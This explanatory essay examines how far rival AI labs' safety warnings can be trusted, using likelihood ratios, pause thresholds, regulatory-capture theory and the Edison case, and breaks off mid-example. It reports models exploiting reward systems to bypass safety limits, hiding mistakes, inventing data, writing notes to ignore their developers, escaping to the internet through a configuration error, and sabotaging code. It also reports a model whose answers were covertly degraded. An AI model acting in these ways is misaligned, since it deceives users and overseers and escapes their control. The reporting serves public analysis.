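# How credible is a safety warning from a commercial competitor?

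## What is a competitor's safety warning, and what makes one credible?

A competitor's safety warning is a company's claim that something in its industry is dangerous, made to its competitors or to the governments that regulate them. For example, an AI developer (a "lab", in the industry's usage) might hear from a rival that a training method they both use produces a dangerous flaw in the finished model. The lab can ignore the warning, test its own models for the flaw, which takes time and staff, or pause training or release until it knows more, though the rival might not do the same. It has to choose before it knows whether the rival is right, and it knows that the rival would profit if the lab slowed down.

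Reinforcement learning could prompt such a message. The leading labs all rely on this method, in which a model improves by trial and error, collecting rewards for completing tasks. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes a worry that more capable models will get better at exploiting the reward system, even bypassing a safety restriction when that raises the score. Employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether their companies' most advanced unreleased models are safe to release. If one company proved that the training method was at fault, the other would probably have the same problem.

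Those two San Francisco companies issue many of these warnings. Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes ChatGPT; Google and Meta are among their competitors. Competitors can also have financial ties. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, at a valuation of about $2 trillion, Google was among the investors in a private share placement and also had a large contract to supply Anthropic with computing power, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

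The *warner* is the company that issues a safety warning. The *recipient* is whoever must decide how to respond, usually a rival lab and sometimes a government.

### Three kinds of warning

A warner can talk about its own model, about a rival's product, or about the technology as a whole.

A developer can warn about its own models, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it disclosed six incidents of misbehaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) lists them. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries that resembled a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent), including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. A rival wants to know whether the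 same thing is happening in its own training runs, but it has only what OpenAI chose to publish. Kai Chen of OpenAI's alignment team told the reporters that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

A company's report that its own model is hard to contain looks like a *statement against interest*, a claim that harms the party making it if people believe it, but it also implies that the model is powerful. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for a candid account of an internal model that misbehaved so badly that the company took it offline. thezvi also noted that OpenAI kept the account off its official social media feed because it feared that readers would see it as self-promotional hype.

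Warnings about a rival's product are easiest to find in the dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely for customers, but both warn policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Companies that keep their weights closed stand to gain from extra scrutiny of these models, which threaten their business. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months, and they can cost less to run. OpenAI's position is more mixed than Anthropic's because it also has an open model.

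The third kind concerns the technology as a whole and usually comes with a request to slow down or to regulate. In June 2026 both companies warned about recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems design and train their successors with little human involvement. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised the idea of a multilateral body that could slow frontier development (work on the most capable general models) if necessary, and that Anthropic proposed a coordinated temporary suspension, on condition that no competitor used it to get ahead. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, said the talk of a slowdown sounded to him like "pre-IPO marketing".

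A company benefits most from a warning about a rival's product, if people believe it, because all the harm falls on the rival. The benefit of a warning about the technology as a whole is harder to judge, because a general slowdown would restrict the company too, though it might hurt weaker competitors more. A warning about the company's own model normally helps it least, unless the warning is also a boast about what the model can do.

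Some warnings belong to more than one kind. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as autonomous agents. It updates earlier work that found failures in models from across the industry, including Anthropic's Claude. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic and one works at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. A rival would find this work harder to dismiss as an attack on its product than a report in which only its own model failed.

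### Truth, sincerity and credibility

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what technology executives have to gain by warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. That is a fair question, but their motives settle less about whether the warning is credible than one might expect.

A warning's *credibility* is how much it should change a reasonable recipient's belief, given what the recipient can know. This is different from whether the warning is true and whether it is sincere, meaning that the warner believes it.

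A warning can be sincere but false. In the opening case, the rival's researchers might really have seen the flaw in their models and blamed the shared training method in good faith, then traced it months later to a bug in their own training environment, which nobody else uses.

Anthropic's warning about open-weight models is self-serving, but its central factual claim is true. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argues that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Anthropic gains commercially if governments act on this warning. Supporters of open models agree that the developer loses control, and see this as the main attraction because no single company can then decide who uses the model. They object to what the closed labs want governments to conclude from it. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump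 administration on AI, says the result could be *regulatory capture*, in which an industry or firm shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public. Sacks could be right about this risk even though developers do lose control of the weights they release.

A warner can also be sincere and have a commercial interest in the warning. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a critic of the large labs, told Tom's Hardware that many of the labs' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but he still thinks commercial considerations play a large part. This is a reason for recipients not to spend much effort judging whether a warner is sincere. They cannot observe sincerity, and a sincere warner who believes every frightening result is less useful than a cynical one who speaks only when the evidence is good.

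### The likelihood ratio

What the recipient needs is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. A ratio of 1 means that the warner would have spoken just as readily either way, and then the recipient learns nothing. Otherwise the recipient takes the odds it gave to the danger beforehand and multiplies them by the ratio:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger) ÷ P(warning if no danger)

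Suppose the lab initially thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the shared method is dangerous. It might then hear a warning from a disinterested tester or from a competitor. The rates below are invented for illustration, and the counts are for 1,000 hypothetical methods like this one, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Disinterested tester | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Warns if the danger is real | 80% | 90% |
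| Warns if it is not | 5% | 45% |
| Likelihood ratio | 16 | 2 |
| True warnings per 1,000 methods | 80 | 90 |
| False warnings per 1,000 methods | 45 | 405 |
| Probability of danger after a warning | 64% | 18% |

Of the tester's 125 warnings, 80 (64%) are true, compared with 90 (about 18%) of the competitor's 495.

The competitor is better at detecting danger, since it misses 10 dangerous methods where the tester misses 20. Its warnings are less credible only because of its 45% false-warning rate. If it issued false warnings as rarely as the tester does, its ratio would be 18 and its warning would raise the probability of danger to 67%, slightly above the tester's figure. The 45% rate does not imply dishonesty, since some false warnings might come from researchers who did not look very hard for the mistake in a result that suited their employer. The recipient's calculation is the same whether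 the false warnings are lies or mistakes.

The warning still carries some information, since it raises the probability of danger from 10% to 18%. A lab that dismisses every rival's warning as marketing is treating a likelihood ratio of 2 as if it were 1. Because the competitor warns so readily, its silence is also informative. If it has examined the method and issues no warning, the probability of danger falls to about 2.0%, slightly lower than the 2.3% after the tester's silence.

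### When a warning justifies a pause

Belief is only half of the decision. The other half is what a pause costs and what it would save. A simple rule is to pause if

probability of danger × avoidable loss > cost of pausing

where the avoidable loss is the part of the harm that the pause would actually prevent. With an avoidable loss of 50 and a cost of 15, in whatever unit the lab likes, the threshold is 15 ÷ 50, or 30%. The tester's warning, at 64%, clears it. The competitor's, at 18%, does not. The same words about the same method justify a pause from one source and not from the other, and the lab need not be reckless or biased to treat them differently.

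The threshold for pausing falls as the avoidable loss rises. At a loss of 100 it falls to 15%, so the competitor's warning is enough to justify a pause. Above 150, the lab should pause even without a warning. The competitor's warning therefore changes the decision only if the avoidable loss is between about 83 and 150, while the tester's changes it between about 23 and 150. Two recipients who trust a warner equally can still respond differently if their starting beliefs differ. A lab that began at 20% instead of 10% would reach 33% after the competitor's warning and should pause.

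Competition affects both sides of the inequality. It raises the cost of pausing, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. If those competitors then release something just as dangerous, the pause also prevents less harm, so the avoidable loss shrinks. Labs appear to reason roughly this way. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now make the commitment depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and is not neutral, but the direction of the change matches the terms of Anthropic's own proposal for a suspension.

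Labs do pause training on evidence from their own systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. A rival deciding whether to pause too had OpenAI's account of what happened, but could not inspect OpenAI's systems as OpenAI could.

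The recipient makes a *false dismissal* if it carries on when the danger is real, and a *false alarm* if it pauses when there is no danger. On the figures above, a false alarm loses 15. A false dismissal loses 50, which is 35 more than pausing would have lost. A lab that ignored all 495 of the competitor's warnings would make 90 false dismissals, for a total avoidable loss of 3,150. If it paused for all of them, it would make 405 false alarms, for a total avoidable loss of 6,075. Ignoring them all loses less, but it leaves 90 dangerous methods in use.

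*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers should treat every unchallenged safety claim as a potential single point of failure, and should make hostile replication and outside audits routine, because a false sense of security could be catastrophic. The argument is about claims that a system is safe, but a lab that dismisses a rival's warning is at least implicitly claiming that its own models are safe. Testing the warning often costs the lab much less than a pause.

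Costs, checkable evidence, outside confirmation and a track record can each make a warning more credible by changing the likelihood ratio. A cost that deterred two thirds of the competitor's false warnings and none of its true ones would cut the false-warning rate from 45% to 15%. The ratio would rise to 6 and the probability of danger to 40%, past the threshold for a pause. Checkable evidence makes a false warning likely to fail in public, and it lets the recipient rely on its own result instead of the warner's word. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged developers for this reason to make falsifiable claims that others could assess with evidence, though Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time. Software security already works somewhat like this. When OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, in October 2026, Brotli released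 updated versions and published a record of the flaw, and nobody had to work out OpenAI's motives. Outside confirmation adds a second ratio. If the disinterested tester confirms the competitor's warning and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 32 and the probability reaches 78%. A track record is more basic, because it gives the recipient grounds for putting the false-warning rate at 45% rather than 5% or 90%.

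## Why would a lab suspect a rival's motives?

How often a competitor issues false warnings depends partly on what it gains when people believe them. A warning might help an AI company by slowing a rival, leading to regulation that suits the company, or making the company look powerful and responsible to customers and investors.

### Slowing a competitor

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later left. Musk had founded a company called X.AI on 9 March, 13 days before the letter's date, according to a Nevada business filing that eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* described that April. The Verge's coverage of a later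 trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, says Musk signed before the company was incorporated, but the filing date contradicts this. Musk was also talking to investors and had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project, according to an April Financial Times report that Fortune (2023) summarised when he launched xAI in July.

The pause would have favoured a newcomer because it applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4. If OpenAI was, say, 18 months ahead of xAI, a six-month pause would have cut the lead to 12 months. xAI could have spent the pause hiring, buying processors and training models up to GPT-4's level. Its first model, Grok-1, came out in November 2023 and was weaker than GPT-4, so the pause would probably not have held xAI back.

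OpenAI might have lost less from the pause than this suggests. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. If that was true, OpenAI would have spent at least part of the pause doing what it had already planned.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from nonprofit status came to trial in 2026. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter, and Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. This answer is weak because a non-binding letter works only by persuasion, and readers would have wanted to know that Musk was about to compete with the labs he was asking to stop. Savitt implied that Musk's concerns about safety grew stronger whenever someone else was in control, according to Axios' *Musk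 casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made a similar point, telling Musk's lawyers that their client was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). OpenAI, which has its own interest here, argues that the lawsuit is an attempt to undercut its growth and help xAI, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*.

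Musk was warning about AI in public by 2014, long before he had a lab to promote, and in 2024 he supported SB 1047, a strict California safety bill that would have covered xAI. His commercial interest was still a good reason to discount his signature, but not the whole letter. Without him and Emad Mostaque, who ran another AI developer, it still had the signatures of academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They did not endorse a pause, which would have restrained their companies, but they agreed that the danger was serious.

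### Regulatory advantage

A company can profit from a warning that leads to regulation, even if it has to obey the regulation itself. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under and shape it for their own benefit. A firm that stands to gain millions from a rule will pay to lobby for it, while the consumers who each lose a few dollars rarely organise against it. Stigler thought that control over the entry of new competitors was one of the main things established firms want from government.

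*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. This can be profitable straight away, even if the competitors stay in business, whereas the traditional tactic of selling below cost to drive them out loses money at first in the hope of recovering it later. Competitors with higher costs produce less or charge more, so the firm can sell more or raise its own price. Its own costs might rise too, but it still comes out ahead if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost.

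Compliance with a safety law could work like this, because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose that a law costs every developer $20 million a year in testing, paperwork and lawyers, and that each developer previously made a 15% profit on its revenue. (These figures are invented.)

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Profit before the law | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
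| Compliance cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 20% |
| Profit after the law | $1.48 billion | −$5 million |

If there are ten of these small firms and the law closes them all, customers who spend $1 billion a year need a new supplier. The large firm recovers its $20 million if it wins about $133 million of that business at its usual margin. If it wins $300 million, it makes an extra $45 million in profit and ends up $25 million a year better off. If the law exempts firms with revenue below $500 million, the small firms stay open and pay nothing, and the large firm is $20 million worse off.

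A law also needs a respectable argument behind it. Bruce Yandle, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, described the usual alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaigned to ban Sunday sales of alcohol on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, welcomed a day without legal competition. Politicians could vote for the ban because of the Baptists and take the bootleggers' money. Anthropic's critics think it is both Baptist and bootlegger, but the bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about alcohol.

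### Sacks's charge and California's law

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, replied on X to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders. Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

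According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things. He said the company had backed California's law only because Congress had failed to act, that it would prefer a single federal standard, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry. A week after the accusation, Dario Amodei published a statement rebutting what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies and stressing his agreement with Vice President JD Vance about maximising AI's benefits. Venture capitalist Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that Hoffman's firm had invested in the company. His praise also doesn't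 answer the charge, since a well-meaning company can still lobby for rules that suit it. Of these responses, a recipient can check only Clark's point about thresholds.

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in 2026. It sorts developers by their revenue and by the computation used to train their largest model.

| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| No model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | None |
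| A model above that level, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents to the state; do not punish whistleblowers |
| A model above that level, revenue over $500 million | All of these, and also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of risk assessments; fines of up to $1 million per violation |

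Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would have cost roughly $100 million in rented computing power at 2025 prices, so the law exempts nearly every startup. It puts the full burden on Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $9 billion a year by the end of 2025, and on its largest competitors. This matches the case in the numerical example where the exemption makes the large firm worse off.

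If Stigler's theory applied, the other large developers should also have supported the bill, but Anthropic was the only major lab to back it. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". A more suspicious reading is that Anthropic, which had published a safety framework in 2023, wanted to make its large rivals do what it was already doing. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks too, and publishing one costs companies of their size very little.

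Sacks's charge is stronger if it is about state regulation in general. Anthropic repeatedly opposed a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws. If many states write their own laws, a startup that sells across the country has to track them all. The thresholds in California's law do not protect it from another state's law that has no thresholds.

By August 2026, Anthropic was asking for much more than transparency and had proposed a regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, to screen advanced models before release. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, describes an exchange on X that month. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it favours exempt companies with low revenue, low training budgets or less capable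 models. In the debate that followed, Sacks predicted that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval, like the queues at the DMV, where Americans renew their driving licences. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He argues that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000, though he accepts that large chains probably find compliance easier.

Exemptions for less capable models protect the startups least likely to threaten Anthropic. A small company that builds a frontier model might take many of Anthropic's customers, and a rule based on capability alone would apply to that company as soon as its model was good enough. SB 53 also has a revenue threshold, so a small frontier developer has lighter duties. Compulsory testing of every sufficiently capable model would not make that distinction, and a queue for testing could hurt a company with one product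 and little cash much more than it hurt Anthropic. The thresholds answer Sacks's charge as it applies to SB 53, but a licensing system would have to be judged separately.

### The dispute over open-weight models

The accusation of capture returned in July 2026 over open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had approached the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration was considering a trade blacklist that would have stopped many American businesses from using Chinese models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. OpenAI signed within hours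 and Google soon afterwards, but Anthropic did not sign.

Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its sales before a stock-market listing. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that Anthropic scares the public about AI models and that this fear "gives them leverage to get regulations done in their favor", according to Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*. Kevin Bryan, who studies innovation at the University of Toronto, defended the company, arguing that the risks are real and that users immediately remove an open model's safeguards.

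Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that barring American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop dangerous users, such as terrorists or hostile armies, because these are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one), and compulsory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

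A blacklist would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so a company that cared only about protecting its business would have had good reason to support one, or at least to keep quiet. Amodei's opposition is therefore some evidence against the simplest version of the charge that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business. The evidence would be stronger if he had written before people began making that charge.

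His proposals would still help Anthropic. Less distillation would mean fewer cheap models trained on Claude's answers, and Chinese competitors would be weaker with fewer chips. Compulsory testing would apply the same rules to open and closed models, but open models might have more trouble passing, since their developers cannot monitor misuse or withdraw them after release. That would benefit Anthropic commercially, but it would also be the correct result if open models really are more dangerous, so we cannot tell from Anthropic's motive whether the proposal is justified.

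The letter accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them. But it argues that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders need tools as good as the attackers' and more people can look for flaws. Amodei thinks the opposite may be true, particularly in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a weapon quickly while a defence takes years. This is a factual disagreement, and Amodei's suggestion that testing should settle it can be sound even if he has a stake in the result.

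### Safety as a brand

A warning can work as advertising. If a company says its technology might soon escape human control, investors may mainly conclude that it is extremely powerful, and cautious customers may decide that the company is the responsible one. Altman has described Anthropic's presentation of its Mythos model as "fear-based marketing".

Suspicion is strongest when labs are preparing to list on the stock market, as Anthropic and OpenAI were when they warned about recursive self-improvement in June 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* discusses the warnings alongside the companies' applications to list. In its warning, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. The figure is relevant to the danger because it concerns how much of AI development AI already does, but a company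 selling a coding tool or shares would also want buyers to know it.

The timing is less suspicious than it looks. The Star pointed out that OpenAI had been calling since 2023 for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capability, long before it filed for a listing. Companies selling shares also have a legal reason to discuss risk, since American investors can sue over material risks left out of a prospectus. That does not explain the blog posts, but it makes a sudden interest in risk at that moment weaker evidence of an ulterior motive.

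Anthropic talks about danger more than its main competitor, OpenAI. A Financial Times analysis of official statements, social media posts and articles from 2026 found that about 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). If a company that warns constantly would do so whether or not it had found a problem, each warning is less informative. But the word count doesn't measure how many of the warnings were false, and a company that had found eight times as many problems as its rival would produce a similar figure.

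In July 2026 Anthropic released a 90-second advertisement that asked "Can AI be trusted?" over images of burning homes, gravestones and facial recognition. It was part of a campaign called "There's Hope in Hard Questions", which also asked who should be in charge of slowing AI down if that became necessary. According to NDTV Profit (2026), Altman posted on 14 July that he had thought it was satire and had kept checking whether the account was an imitation with a misspelled name. Many viewers found the film alarmist, and Anthropic said it wanted to promote public discussion.

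Altman's reaction is weak evidence because he was mocking a competitor's advertisement. But the campaign does show that Anthropic expected concern about AI to help its brand, which is a reason to expect it to issue some warnings even when it has found nothing new. A lab deciding whether to change its training methods in response to a warning can ignore the film, because it contains no test results.

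### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic has also cited safety as the reason for conduct that directly hindered its rivals. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. In one paragraph of the 319-page system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic wrote that when users made requests related to frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it would weaken the answers without telling them. By contrast, Fable 5 openly passed restricted requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model.

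*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, quotes the methods from the system card. A classifier, a program that sorts requests, would detect the subject. Anthropic could then alter the user's instructions, adjust the model's internal activity as it composed an answer ("steering vectors"), or apply small changes to the model's weights. A researcher might therefore have blamed a failed experiment on their own idea when Anthropic had deliberately made the advice worse. Forethought points out that this plausibly contradicted Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's published account of how the model should behave. Under the Constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or be open about where it is falling short.

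*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That share is small, but it might include many of the people trying to build competing models. Some reports made the limits sound more secret than they were. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said that the documentation did not disclose them, though critics had found them in the system card.

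Dean Ball's criticism probably did the most damage. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and a former White House AI adviser, and does not run a competing lab. He wrote on X that degrading answers to machine-learning researchers without telling them was "shockingly hostile and a terrible look". In another post he called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". His complaint was partly about other people's credibility. If one lab uses safety as a cover for hindering competitors, or appears to, those who hear later safety claims will think them more likely to be self-serving, even when the claims come from people who had nothing to do with it.

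Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the danger is that AI will speed up its own development, the lab with the best model should let everyone else use it but agree not to use it for frontier research itself. In his view, the frontier would then not advance. Anthropic had done the reverse, restricting outsiders' use of its model while continuing to use it internally. Howard's proposal has its own problems, since the other labs would catch up and one of them would then have the best model. But his objection suggests a useful way to test any safety measure, by checking whether the company also applies it to its own work.

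Anthropic gave up the secrecy within about a day, apologising and saying that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and developers who connect to Fable 5 through their own software receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, and *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports two justifications. The first is openly commercial. The company's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems, a rule Anthropic called standard in the industry. The second is that foreign adversaries might use the model to improve their chips and software. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but thought that Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Making the refusals visible also does not answer a complaint from Will Brown of Prime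 Intellect, an open-source AI startup, who said that Anthropic had seemed to be telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

A rival lab can reasonably trust Anthropic's safety claims somewhat less after this, at least when those claims give it a reason to do less research. But the rival has learned nothing about whether recursive self-improvement is dangerous.

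### What warnings have cost, and who gains from dismissing them

If Anthropic's warnings were only a marketing strategy, they sometimes backfired. When Washington barred foreign nationals from using its newest models in June 2026, some technologists blamed the company's own repeated warnings. The restrictions took Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label limits how military agencies and defence contractors can use Anthropic's products.

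These losses are weaker evidence than they might seem. The Pentagon dispute was about conditions of use, not a warning, and a company can misjudge how much a marketing strategy will cost. Anthropic also prospered despite the losses. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and Axios thinks the caution and stubbornness that isolated the company also helped it take the lead. Still, the claim that warnings are simply profitable doesn't explain why most of Anthropic's competitors issue fewer of them.

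Employees provide somewhat better evidence. On 28 July 2026, workers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and other labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development. By 2 August, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Willison (2026). Many people in these jobs hold shares in their employers. A slowdown could reduce the value of those shares, or protect it by keeping the leading companies ahead. But an engineer gains much less than a chief executive from favourable regulation, and because the signatories work for competing companies, the petition is hard to explain as a plan to hurt any one of them.

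The people who dismiss warnings have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Gavin Baker, an investor who attacked Amodei in August 2026 for turning the public against AI, said he was worried about opposition to data centres and the difficulty of doing business. The signatories of the July letter include Nvidia, which sells the processors that run open-weight models; Andreessen Horowitz, which funds startups; and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. When Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of exploiting a report on AI-assisted espionage to get open models regulated out of existence, he worked for Meta, which had released many of them.

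A recipient should discount these dismissals just as it discounts warnings. Suppose that a chip seller dismisses 90% of false warnings and 80% of true ones, because it has chips to sell either way. Its dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 90, or about 0.89. In the earlier example, a competitor's warning raised the probability of danger from 10% to 18%, and the chip seller's dismissal would lower it only to about 16.5%. A self-interested denial cancels a self-interested warning only if it is as informative as the warning was.

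### Edison and the genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the *genetic fallacy*. A commercial motive makes a company more likely to warn when there is no danger, which brings the likelihood ratio (the probability of a warning if the danger is real, divided by its probability if there is none) closer to 1. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the ratio fell below 1, meaning that the company warned more readily about harmless things than about dangerous ones. A motive to exaggerate does not normally have that effect, so at worst the warning leaves the recipient's belief unchanged.

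Thomas Edison had an obvious motive for his campaign against alternating current. In the late 1880s his company sold direct current at about 110 volts, which could serve only customers within about a mile of a power station. George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which could travel much further because transformers could raise it to 1,000 volts or more for transmission and lower it again for customers. In February 1888, as Westinghouse took business from it, the Edison company published a pamphlet with "A Warning" in its title that listed people killed by high-voltage current. Later that year Harold Brown, an engineer who campaigned against alternating current, killed dogs with it in public demonstrations that Edison's laboratory had helped him prepare.

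Some of the danger was real. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died above a Manhattan street when he touched a low-voltage wire that had come into contact with a high-voltage line elsewhere. High-voltage direct current, which many street lamps used, could also kill. Much of the danger therefore came from the voltage and poor insulation, and would have existed without Westinghouse.

Edison sold direct current, and his remedy suited his business. He wrote in the *North American Review* the following month that burying the wires would only move the danger into manholes and houses, that the law should limit voltages, and that he would prefer to prohibit alternating current entirely. New York instead cut down dangerous overhead wires and moved lines underground, and better insulation and wiring codes later made high voltages much safer. The city would have left the wires up if it had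 ignored Edison because of his commercial interest, but doing everything he asked would have banned the system that went on to electrify most of the world.

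## How much can a warner with an interest convey by words alone?

New Yorkers in 1889 could guess that Edison wanted tighter limits on high voltages than the danger justified, but they still had to work out how dangerous the wires were. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models this problem. A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The two want slightly different decisions. The messages are *cheap talk*: the sender gives up nothing by sending them, they bind nobody, and they contain nothing that anyone can verify. A company's blog post that calls a training method dangerous is close to cheap talk if the company publishes no test results and doesn't change its own conduct.

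### Why exact reports fail

Suppose the severity of a danger is a number between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic), with every value equally likely. Only the warner knows the value. The recipient chooses a response between 0 (carry on as before) and 1 (stop work completely), and wants it to equal the severity. The warner wants the response to exceed the severity by an amount *b*, its bias, which the recipient knows. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants.

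Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the recipient believed exact figures, a warner that found a severity of 0.4 would report 0.5 and get the response it wanted. The recipient could foresee this and subtract 0.1 from every figure, but then the warner would report 0.6. Each correction leads to a larger exaggeration, so the recipient can't rely on exact figures.

Vaguer messages can work. Suppose the warner says only "minor" or "serious", and the recipient responds to each word with the average severity of the dangers it describes. If "serious" meant anything above 0.5, the responses would be 0.25 and 0.75. A warner that knew of a danger of severity 0.45 would want a response of 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say "serious", as would any warner whose danger was above 0.4. Once the recipient noticed, it would lower its responses to 0.2 and 0.7, and then warners would say "serious" for any danger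 above 0.35.

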